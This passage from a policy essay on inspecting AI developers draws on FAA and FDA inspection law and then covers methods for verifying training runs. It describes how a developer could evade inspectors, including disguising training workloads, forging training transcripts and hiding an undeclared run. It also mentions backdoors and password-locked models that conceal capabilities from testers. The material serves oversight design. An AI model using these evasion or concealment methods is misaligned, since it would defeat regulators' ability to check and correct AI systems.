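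Other provisions protect the company employees who act for the FAA. The agency must approve each new member of a manufacturer's ODA unit, and neither the agency nor the company may forbid members to talk to FAA staff. The law now bars supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with members' work for the FAA, including by threatening or harassing them or giving them duties that conflict with that work. These rules address the pressure that Boeing's survey found, but members still depend on the company for their pay and promotion.

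The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in its 2021 audit, and its website still lists two as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule, under which Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across many revised documents. The other is to set proper procedures for the FAA group that oversees pilot training, where an official had agreed to remove MCAS from the manual.

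### The door plug and the return of delegated work

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The failure was in production, not design. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair rivets, and the aircraft left without the four bolts that held the panel in place. Boeing could find no record of the removal, so even an inspector with full access to the company's files would have found no evidence there that anyone had opened the panel.

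The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage:

| Company | Product audits | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| Spirit AeroSystems | 13 | 6 | 7 |

Boeing failed 37 percent of the FAA's audits, and the agency recorded 97 alleged violations at the company. Each audit covered one part of the production process, so the results do not mean that 37 percent of the aircraft were unsafe. The FAA had always had the power to carry out these audits. Its administrator at the time, Michael Whitaker, told the Senate that June that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on paperwork and too little on inspection.

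The inspector general's later audit of 737 and 787 production also found weaknesses at the FAA that limited its ability to identify and resolve Boeing's production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth.

The FAA also capped production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month and put more inspectors in the factories. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the ODA unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply. The member refused, and the FAA learned of it. The 2020 Act had been in force for about three years by then, but it had not ended this kind of pressure.

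Later that month the FAA returned some of the delegated work. In 2019 it had stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From 29 September 2025 Boeing could issue them again for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA said that sharing this work would let its inspectors spend more time watching the aircraft being built. In October it raised the MAX production cap to 42 a month.

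## Refusals, warrants and trade secrets

Boeing had little choice but to admit FAA auditors to its factory in 2024, because it cannot sell airliners without the agency's certificates. A company that depended less on its regulator might refuse an inspection. The FDA and FAA deter refusals in different ways, and the Constitution limits what either agency can do without a judge's approval.

### When a drug company refuses

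The law once required FDA inspectors to get the owner's permission to enter, yet made it a crime to refuse them. The Supreme Court struck the provision down for this inconsistency in 1952. President Eisenhower asked for a replacement in the next State of the Union address, and Congress removed the need for permission in 1953, according to John Fleder's 1989 paper *Administrative Inspections by the Food and Drug Administration*. Fleder ran the Justice Department office that handled FDA cases.

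It is now a crime to refuse inspectors entry or access to records they may lawfully see. In February 1986 a drug company and two of its officers pleaded guilty to felony charges for such refusals. Prosecution does not get an inspector into the building, so the FDA can also ask a court for an administrative warrant, which authorises the inspection. In the 1980s Justice Department lawyers usually reviewed a warrant request within 48 hours, and it then went to a magistrate judge. A deputy marshal could accompany the inspector if the FDA expected resistance. In fiscal 1988 the agency sought warrants for only 12 of its more than 20,000 inspections.

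In 2012 Congress added a sanction that works faster than a prosecution. Under section 501(j) of the Act, a drug counts as adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the plant "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection or refuses to permit one. The FDA doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the drug itself. Since shipping an adulterated drug is illegal, a manager who keeps an inspector out puts the plant's whole output at risk. The rule also covers foreign plants, which American prosecutors can't easily reach. Congress extended it to medical devices in 2017.

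Congress told the FDA to explain what the four verbs mean. The examples in the FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) include:

- Delaying: staff leave the inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time, without the documents or people she needs.
- Denying: managers send the workers home and tell her the plant isn't making anything.
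- Limiting: the company deletes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or locks the file so that she can't search or sort it.
- Refusing: nobody answers her calls, although people are plainly at work inside.

The agency accepts reasonable explanations. A plant can require an inspector to put on sterile clothing before entering a sterile area, or take extra time to fetch records it stores elsewhere. The spreadsheet example would apply to AI almost unchanged, since a developer could export a training run's log without the column that identifies the data.

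Industry lawyers complain that "delay" and "limit" are too vague for such a severe penalty. In *A Warning Letter on FDA's Expansive Interpretation of Its Facilities-Inspection Authority*, Ellison, Walsh and Hull (2015) wrote that the 2014 version of the guidance read "like a list of FDA inspectors' pet peeves". They feared that a company could lose its right to sell for pausing to ask whether a demand was lawful. They pointed out that section 704 does not expressly let inspectors take photographs, question employees or read records held at another site.

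Their argument about photographs is weak. They wrote that no court had confirmed the FDA's authority to take photographs, but Fleder cites several decisions that accepted photography, including a 1976 ruling about a grocery warehouse in Iowa. Their argument about records is stronger, because section 704 covers "all things therein" and a file on a remote server may not be in the building. An AI law would face the same problem, because a developer's engineers may work hundreds of miles from the data centre that stores their logs. Legislators could avoid it by covering all the records a company controls, wherever it keeps them.

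### When an aircraft maker refuses

The FAA rarely has to compel access, because an applicant that withholds evidence doesn't get its certificate. Under the U.S. Code, the agency can reinspect an aircraft or the holder of a production certificate at any time after certification. The FAA can then amend, suspend or revoke the certificate if it decides that safety and the public interest require that action.

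The company can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that also investigates accidents. An appeal normally puts the FAA's order on hold, and the Board has 60 days to decide. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The company then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the Board must answer within five days.

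The FAA's inspection rules for applicants do not mention records, but the U.S. Code's *Evidence* provision lets the agency subpoena witnesses and records from anywhere in the country for an investigation. If a company defies a court order to comply, the court can punish it for contempt. Disobeying the subpoena is also a crime in itself, punishable by up to a year in prison under the U.S. Code's *Refusing to appear or produce records*.

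The FAA's fines are small compared with its power over certificates. Under the U.S. Code, a large company faces a fine of up to $75,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The FAA can impose up to $1.2 million itself but must go to federal court for more. A company that refused an inspection would reach that limit in 16 days at the maximum fine. Waiting for a certificate can cost more than the daily fine, since the manufacturers estimate that a delayed project costs over $100,000 a day.

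The FAA (2025) found hundreds of violations and proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, the most the law allowed. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan) reports that Boeing paid in full in January 2026. In May 2024, Congress had tripled the maximum fine the FAA can impose on its own, from $400,000, but only for violations after that.

Under the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Compliance and Enforcement Process* (2023), staff generally take no enforcement action against a company that is willing and able to correct a problem, unless the violation is serious enough to warrant it. A separate programme encourages companies to report their own violations. An agency that relies on manufacturers to report design changes has good reason to be lenient with companies that are candid, provided it keeps the heavier penalties for those that hide information.

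### When officials need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector asked to enter the working area of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, and the owner refused. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, although Congress had authorised such inspections without one.

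The Court made these warrants fairly easy to get. An agency can show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry, and doesn't need evidence that the business has broken the law.

Some industries have less protection. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and asked the owner for his licence and his record of the vehicles he held. He had neither. They checked serial numbers in the yard against a police computer and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because dismantling vehicles was a "closely regulated" business, whose owner could expect little privacy from inspectors. Even in such a business, an inspection without a warrant has to pass three tests:

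1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners to expect inspections and what they will cover, and must limit the time, place and scope so that officers can't search as they please.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a narrower view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city law required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. It also rejected the argument that hotels are closely regulated. The Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining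 and automobile junkyards.

Drug manufacturing is not among the four, but lower courts have allowed the FDA to inspect drug plants without a warrant. In the leading decision Fleder cites, from 1981, a federal appeals court observed that "virtually every phase of the drug industry is heavily regulated". A trial court in Missouri had ruled the other way in 1977, but the 1981 decision came from the appeals court that covers Missouri. All these rulings predate *Patel*. They would probably survive it, since drugs have been federally regulated since 1906 and a contaminated batch can kill people, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

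### Whether AI developers are closely regulated

Courts could allow warrantless inspections of AI developers even though the industry is new. Vehicle dismantling was a fairly new business when the Court decided *Burger*, although the Court treated it as a branch of the much older trade in scrap and second-hand goods. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court reasoned that a test based only on an industry's age would be absurd because it would exempt nuclear power from warrantless inspections. A government lawyer could argue that frontier AI is another new industry that could cause enormous harm.

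*Patel* makes that argument harder to win. The Court discounted rules that hotels shared with many other businesses, and AI developers could likewise argue that they are mostly subject to the same privacy, consumer and employment laws as any software company. The Court also asked whether the business itself posed a clear and significant risk to public welfare. Gun shops and coal mines plainly do, but a developer's lawyers would call the danger from a training run speculative. Rory Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required for most government inspection*, read the decision as narrowing the whole exception.

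Congress could strengthen its case for inspecting without a warrant by creating a full system of registration, record-keeping and scheduled inspections. Courts may still resist treating an industry as closely regulated as soon as a new inspection law takes effect, because a legislature could then avoid the warrant requirement for any business it chose.

The three *Burger* tests would also limit what inspectors could do. A law that allowed two visits during each large training run, at named data centres and for listed records, might pass the third test. Salvador's proposed board could ask for all information relevant to its task, and a power to seize all of that information at any time would probably fail. States might also be limited by their own constitutions. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state constitution, five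 years after the Supreme Court upheld the Brooklyn junkyard search in *Burger*.

A legislature would therefore be taking a considerable risk if it relied on this exception alone.

### Warrants, prior review and licences

Three other legal routes into an AI company are on firmer ground:

| Route | What the regulator needs | Can it surprise the company? | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative warrant | A judge's approval, based on a neutral plan or specific evidence | Yes | The judge may limit what inspectors can examine |
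| Review before compliance | A written demand that the company can challenge | No | The company has time to alter records |
| Consent through a licence | A law that requires a licence | Yes, if the licence terms allow it | A developer may train without applying |

Administrative warrants suit an industry with few companies. An AI regulator could adopt a plan to inspect every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP once. That plan would easily satisfy *Barlow's* because it singles nobody out. A judge can approve the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

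Courts have disagreed about whether a warrant based on one employee's complaint can cover the whole workplace. Fleder argued that FDA inspectors should see everything, because a company could otherwise clean up the area in question and hide violations elsewhere. If an engineer reported that her employer had concealed one training run, a narrow warrant might not let inspectors look for a second. A regulator that already had a neutral inspection plan could use it to justify the wider search.

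Letting a company seek a judge's review before it complies works well for documents. Under *Patel*, officials can issue a subpoena without first showing probable cause to suspect a violation, and a judge gets involved only if the company objects. But an employee could delete a log in seconds while the lawyers argue. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about hotel registers, and suggested that police who reasonably suspect tampering could guard the register until the hearing. An AI law could require the developer to copy the disputed logs immediately into sealed storage, which officials would not open until a judge had ruled.

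Licensing comes closest to the FAA's approach. A developer would have to agree to inspections to get permission to train a large model. However, courts limit the conditions that governments can attach to a permit. Requiring access to training logs is closely connected to the purpose of the licence, but requiring access to the chief executive's personal phone would be much harder to defend. A licence also binds only those who apply, so the regulator would still need warrants for a developer that trained in secret.

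Regulators can gather some evidence without entering a site. After Dow Chemical refused an inspection in the late 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency hired a commercial photographer to fly over the plant. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that the aerial photography was lawful, partly because the agency had not used sophisticated surveillance equipment unavailable to the public. Aerial pictures of a data centre's cooling plant would probably also be lawful, but they would reveal very little about what the chips are doing.

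### What happens to the secrets inspectors see

Developers may fear a leak more than the inspection itself. A training method can be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and it loses most of its value once the rival has it. Three federal laws protect the secrets that FDA inspectors bring back:

- Under 21 U.S.C. 331(j), it is a crime to reveal a trade secret about a method or process that the FDA learned through an inspection, or to use it for personal advantage. Officials may share it within their department and with the courts in cases under the Act, and the law does not authorise them to withhold it from Congress.
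- Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, any federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job. This law covers FAA staff as well.
- The Freedom of Information Act lets members of the public request government records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In a 2019 case about grocery stores, the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

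Suppose an inspector copies a file that lists the proportions of code, books and web pages in a developer's training data. If she described it to a friend at a rival company, she would commit a crime. If the rival requested the file under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency could refuse. The agency could still publish any mismatch between the proportions in the file and those the developer had declared.

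According to Fleder, courts have not accepted the possibility of a leak as a reason to block an inspection. A law modelled on section 331(j) might be too strict in one respect, because it would stop an AI regulator from passing a secret method to experts outside its own department, such as those in the intelligence agencies, unless Congress made an exception. These laws also only punish people who leak, so they don't stop a thief from breaking into the regulator's computers.

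*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main constitutional precedent on secrets a company must give to a regulator. Monsanto had submitted health and safety data to get approval for its pesticides. The government wanted to publish some of the data and use them when reviewing competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes one.

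The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data from that period could be a taking that required compensation. From 1978 the law specified in advance how the government would use companies' data. The Court found no taking of data submitted under those terms, because Monsanto had chosen to submit them in return for the right to sell pesticides.

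On this reasoning, *Monsanto* would do little to stop inspectors from examining training methods in confidence, because the developer would keep its secret. It would matter more if the regulator published a method, or learned a safety technique from one developer and required a competitor to use it. It could also protect secrets that developers had already shared under a promise of confidentiality. Even if there is a taking, the usual remedy is compensation rather than an injunction.

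A developer could reply that it never made a bargain like Monsanto's. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. If training a model is an ordinary lawful activity, permission to do it may not be a special benefit either. Congress would be in a better position if it identified a specific hazard, as it did with pesticides, and promised confidentiality from the start.

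### The First Amendment objection

Some legal scholars object to compelled disclosure on free speech grounds. Eric Goldman argued in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022) that governments violate the First Amendment when they force internet platforms to reveal how they make editorial decisions. He was writing about content moderation, but a developer could make a similar argument about how it chooses training data or teaches a model which questions to refuse.

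The First Amendment objection is stronger against a duty to write reports than against inspection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services assess how their products might harm children. The court did so even though the reports were for state officials and not the public, because companies still had to give an opinion on a contested subject. A developer required to assess its model's dangers in writing could rely on that ruling. An inspector who reads an existing log of chips and dates doesn't ask the company to give an opinion. But if she chose companies because she disliked their models' political answers, they would have a serious First Amendment claim.

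### A penalty for a model the company never sells

"Adulterated" is a powerful label because drug companies make their money by selling drugs. An AI law could create a similar status, perhaps "uninspected", for any model whose developer delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection. If the status only prohibited sale, the developer's engineers could still use the model to write software or design its successor.

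The prohibition would therefore have to cover running the model for any purpose, training it further and copying it to another site. It should also cover using the model's outputs to train a new one. Otherwise the developer could transfer much of what the uninspected model had learned to a successor that the prohibition did not cover.

Fines on the FAA's scale would not achieve this. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of $75,000 a day comes to about $27 million a year, or 0.14 percent of revenue. An order to stop training would cost far more. If the developer had 25,000 chips and each cost $2 an hour, leaving them idle would waste $1.2 million a day, 16 times the fine.

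A ban on internal use is harder to enforce than a ban on adulterated drugs. Officials can find tablets in warehouses, pharmacies and ports, but a model can run inside the developer's own data centre without any outsider noticing. When the developer rents its computing, the law could require the cloud company to stop running the model, much as a wholesaler must stop shipping an adulterated drug. When the developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud company to order, so the threat of prosecuting executives who knowingly kept the model running would matter more.

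The law could go further and require the developer to delete the model. There is some precedent in a 2021 Federal Trade Commission settlement, which required the photo app maker Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. But deletion would destroy the evidence inspectors had come to see, so it makes little sense while the company is still refusing them entry. Officials could instead order the developer to preserve the model and stop using it.

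The complaint that "delay" and "limit" are vague would be even stronger for AI models than it is for drugs. Hospitals and banks might depend on a model, and they could lose it because the developer's lawyers took an extra day to answer a request. A regulator could first freeze further training and internal use, and withdraw the model from customers only if the refusal continued. The FAA's emergency procedure offers a way to review such an order quickly. On the same timetable, a developer that received a freeze on Monday would know by the following Monday whether the emergency order stood, but its chips would be idle until then.

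## Using inspection powers to verify a training run

Inspectors at an AI company need the developer's own account of its training run so that they have something to check. Salvador's 2024 proposal, *Certified Safe*, would require developers to submit this account before training begins. A new agency, the Federal AI Administration, would review it and decide whether training could start.

### What the developer would declare

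The scheme covers any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, including fine-tuning. The application for authorisation has five parts:

- Model details: the structure of the network, the training data and where the developer plans to release the model.
- Training timeline: the exact number of operations, divided among pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other stage.
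- Checkpoint capability estimates: predicted test scores at several points in the run, each with a tolerance range.
- Safety measures: frequent tests during training, and precautions strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one predicted.
- Site security: protection for every place that trains or stores the model.

Inspections would continue after the board authorised the run. Officials would confirm that the precautions were in use and that the training matched the authorisation. The developer would test the model at each agreed checkpoint and compare the scores with its predictions. If it had predicted 40 to 50 percent on a test of hacking skill and the model scored 65, it would have to revise its later predictions and might have to strengthen its security. The board could pause a run, for example if a model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training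 and looked likely to improve much further.

Salvador thinks developers would have good reason to predict carefully, since a high forecast would require expensive precautions and a low one could lead to a pause. But the developer runs these tests itself, on files it supplies. It could get reassuring scores by testing a checkpoint from a smaller run, so officials also need evidence of where each checkpoint came from.

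### What has changed since 2024

Salvador's scheme relied on a reporting duty that ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required owners of large computing clusters to report their location and capacity. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵. *Certified Safe* rates secret large-scale training as a "shallow" (readily solvable) problem partly because of this duty. Without it, a regulator would need another way to find the data centres.

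A fixed threshold also catches fewer of the capable models over time. Salvador cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held from August 2024, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP then would need about 9 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, and its developer wouldn't have to apply. Lowering the threshold would bring in many smaller companies, whose applications could overwhelm the agency. Salvador would let the agency move the threshold in either direction, but he counts this among the "deep" problems that need much more work.

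Developers can also improve a model's results after training by using more computing to run it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. None of the compute thresholds the paper reviews places any duty on the computing used to run a model.

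Salvador expected pretraining to account for the vast majority of training compute, in a run lasting several months. His timeline includes the later stages, but their compute may need to be counted separately. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, calculates the compute for each stage. Every reinforcement-learning stage used 32 extra chips only to run a model that scored the answers. An inspector who counted only the chips that updated the weights would miss these extra chips.

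Proposals for international agreements differ widely on how much compute a training run should be allowed to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which specify thresholds. Those four would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the eight treat training after the main run separately, and one of these two would ban any such training above 10²³ FLOP.

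### Checking the amount of compute

An inspector can estimate how much computing a cluster did from four numbers: the chips, their peak speed, the time they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved on average. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out this calculation for audits of cloud companies, based on their allocation logs, billing records and usage data. For 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40 percent utilisation:

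100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The model itself gives a second estimate. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token. A parameter is one of the learned numbers in the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Two of the six operations produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. Some models use only part of their weights on any one token, so the calculation counts only these active parameters. For a model with 10¹² active parameters and 5.2 × 10¹³ tokens:

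6 × 10¹² × 5.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The first estimate depends on hardware and the second on the model and its data, so a developer that wanted to hide part of a run would have to falsify both kinds of evidence and make them agree.

Suppose the developer of this model reports training it on only 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. That comes to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under Salvador's threshold, so the developer never applied for authorisation. At 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, the cluster would have finished the declared run in 26 days. The electricity bills show that the chips were busy for all 90 days, so the inspector has to account for the other 64.

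There are plenty of innocent explanations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the main uses of computing at a frontier developer, which include experiments, evaluations, the company's own coding and research agents, and service to customers. It expects developers to track their computing closely because it costs so much, but warns that sorting it into categories is difficult. Chips also break down, and engineers may have to repeat part of a run. After going through the records, the inspector might reach this result:

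| Use of the cluster | Equivalent days | Computing capacity (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 26 | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Answering customers | 30 | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |
| Separate experiments | 15 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Failures and repairs | 4 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Unexplained | 15 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

If the developer spent the 15 unexplained days training the same model, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over the threshold.

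Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. If the developer claimed that its chips had averaged only 12 percent of peak speed, the declared run would fill almost the whole 90 days. The inspector couldn't reject this claim without checking it, because Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, measured between 27 and 41 percent when they trained a small language model with standard software, but only about 5 percent with their own specialised software. The inspector could settle the question by timing the developer's training code on a few of its chips.

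### Records of the run

Suppose the developer now attributes the 15 unexplained days to evaluations. Several kinds of record could help the inspector to test that:

| Record | What it helps to establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Which jobs ran on which chips, and when | The developer chooses the job names |
| Power data | How hard the chips were working | Other work can look like training |
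| Code | What a job was written to do | Staff may hand over a different version |
| Data manifest, a list of the training files | What the model learned from, and in what order | The list may leave out files |
| Saved checkpoints | How the weights changed during the run | They may come from another run |

The inspector would start with the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. If it had assigned 100,000 chips to a job called "evaluation" for 15 consecutive days, she would ask for that job's code and output. The output would show whether the job produced test scores, as an evaluation does, or new weights, as training does. A job that read trillions of tokens of text and saved a checkpoint every few hours was almost certainly training.

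Power data can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's labels. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) sampled the power draw of a single Nvidia chip ten million times a second and could separate training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training as running a finished model. For three of the four, their improved detector caught training at least 99 percent of the time without having seen the disguise being tested.

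A meter for a whole data centre provides much weaker evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five non-training loads with the rhythm of training, and its methods classified all five as training. One was a stream of user requests that arrived in regular bursts. A decoy could also fool a sensor on the chip by calculating each update to the weights and then discarding it. Power use is also a poor guide to the amount of useful work. The chips that trained OPEN-1B drew about half their maximum power while doing arithmetic at about 5 percent of their peak rate.

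If an AI law copied the FDA's exclusion for research data without suitable exceptions, inspectors might lose access to the code, the manifest and the checkpoints, leaving little evidence besides electricity bills.

### Re-running part of the training

A saved checkpoint proves little on its own, but an inspector can test whether the declared training would really have produced it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed doing this with a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in the order the model saw them and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector repeats only a sample:

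1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each.
2. It gives the regulator a cryptographic hash of each part of the transcript. A hash is a secure kind of checksum, so the developer can't change a file later without changing its hash.
3. The inspector picks some segments at random, after receiving the hashes.
4. She loads the checkpoint from the start of each segment and repeats the training with the recorded data.
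5. She compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint that the developer saved at the end of the segment.

If the developer trained on a hidden set of hacking manuals during a segment, rerunning that segment on the declared data won't produce the same weights. Because the developer must hand over the hashes before the inspector chooses segments, it can't prepare convincing files for only the chosen ones.

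In *SciCheck* (2026), the random choice of segments depends on a number that doesn't exist until the developer has committed to its checkpoints. The developer commits at regular intervals and can then delete the segments that weren't chosen, which saves storage because one checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. *OVIG* (2026) describes a similar process for a company that hires another to train a model and pays only if every sampled segment passes.

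The cost depends on how much of the training run the inspector repeats. *ReplayAudit* (2026) modelled a run of 100 training steps and found that a full audit would cost about 20 times as much as checking five samples. Repeating 1 percent of the run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 chips nine days and cost about $4.3 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the transcript contains the developer's most valuable methods. Shavit proposes doing the re-running on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connections. The developer would load its files there, and the regulator would learn only whether they matched the hashes and passed the tests. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running of this kind can verify practically every property of a training run, including its data, because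 the trusted data centre receives the entire transcript.

### Why the weights may not match

An honest developer's weights will usually differ slightly from the inspector's. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. A cluster does an enormous number of additions, and different chips may do them in different orders.

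Inspectors therefore have to accept approximate matches, and a dishonest developer could use that tolerance to hide small changes. Sampling can also miss changes, just as it can miss problems in patients' charts and aircraft parts. If a developer used undeclared data in 100 of a run's 1,000 segments, an inspector who repeats 20 segments chosen at random has an 88 percent chance of catching it, but only a 2 percent chance if the developer altered a single segment. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input.

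Their own model, OPEN-1B, removes the tolerance. They forced every calculation into a fixed order, so that anyone can repeat a training step on a different kind of chip and get exactly the same weights. They recorded a hash at every step, and want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. This method made training about five times slower than with standard software. The run also used only about one eighty-thousandth of the compute in the example above. A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown for an audit, so regulators would probably have to work with approximate matches.

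A developer might also try to forge a whole transcript, including checkpoints that pass the test. Shavit acknowledged that no method was provably secure against this, and that researchers had already beaten the original scheme on which he built. Inspectors can make forgery harder by combining checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests limiting the computing available for making a fake, which requires knowing what every chip was doing. The 15 unexplained days in the example are suspicious partly because the developer could have used them to make a fake. The paper also suggests testing whether the checkpoints improve at the rate predicted by scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute.

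Reinforcement learning is harder to check than pretraining, where the developer can commit to the full list of data on the first day. During reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material by attempting tasks, and Shavit found no obvious way to commit to that material in advance. The developer could instead save every attempt and score, recording hashes during training. An inspector could then repeat the updates to the weights. But she would still have to establish that the attempts were genuine, and a task that used a live website might not produce the same result if she repeated it.

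### Finding a run that nobody declared

A developer could pass all these tests and still have trained a second model in secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work as separate problems. For the second, it proposes recording a hash and a timestamp for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The method depends on equipment that the operator can't tamper with, so a regulator would need the power to install that equipment as well as to visit.

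Shavit would inspect the chips themselves. Each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random times, and the developer would have to produce a matching transcript for every hash that inspectors found. Take a developer with 100,000 chips that passes a legal limit and then adds another 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year. The extra training would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4 percent of the total. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, 95 percent of those 4,000 will have saved at least one in any 30-day period. The chance that inspecting 60 randomly chosen chips over the year exposes the run is therefore:

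1 − (1 − 0.04 × 0.95)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.90

Sixty chips is a manageable number, but the calculation assumes that the regulator has a complete list of the developer's chips and that each chip reliably records its memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that such recording was one to five years away. Until it exists, inspectors would have to rely mainly on accounting for computing time.

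### Matching the tested model to the released one

An AI developer would have to prove that the model it releases is the one that officials tested, much as an aircraft maker has to prove that the part it tests matches the design. *Certified Safe* warns that a company could get one model certified and then release another.

In the simplest case, officials could compare a hash of the approved model file with a hash of the file in use, much as FAA inspectors use checksums for aircraft software. They would have to calculate the second hash on the machines that serve customers, at a time they choose, because a developer could otherwise show them a copy of the approved file while running a different one.

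A model can be linked to the training run that produced it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that records hashes while it trains a model and signs them electronically. Anyone who receives the model can then check whether it has been altered since. The prototype handles only fairly simple models that classify or predict from tables and images, but signing a hash doesn't become much harder as the model file grows.

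A mismatch can have an innocent explanation. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely even if the model behaves almost the same. The law could require developers to submit the compressed version for testing. Officials would also need to record the instructions and filters used with the model, because a developer can remove a safety filter without changing the weights.

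A matching hash doesn't rule out a model with a hidden mode. Salvador cites research on "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model unless the user enters a secret phrase. The tested and released files would be identical, and only the developer would know the phrase. The training records might reveal the hidden mode, since someone had to train the model to respond to the phrase.

### A rule for later changes

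Developers often keep training a model after they release it, for example to fix a security flaw. Salvador would have them notify the regulator of planned safety fixes and repeat a sample of the tests, generally without taking the model out of service. Developers that change a model before approval would have to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests already completed.

A duty to report further training above a certain size would miss some important changes. At 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, the cluster in the example would perform 10²³ FLOP in about 42 minutes, so a limit at that level would catch any substantial new stage of training. But removing a model's safety training can take far less computing. The law could also require a report whenever the developer removes a safeguard or gives the model access to new tools, however little training that takes. The limit should apply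 to the total training since the last test, so that a developer can't avoid reporting a large change by dividing it into many small ones.

### How much of the model officials can see

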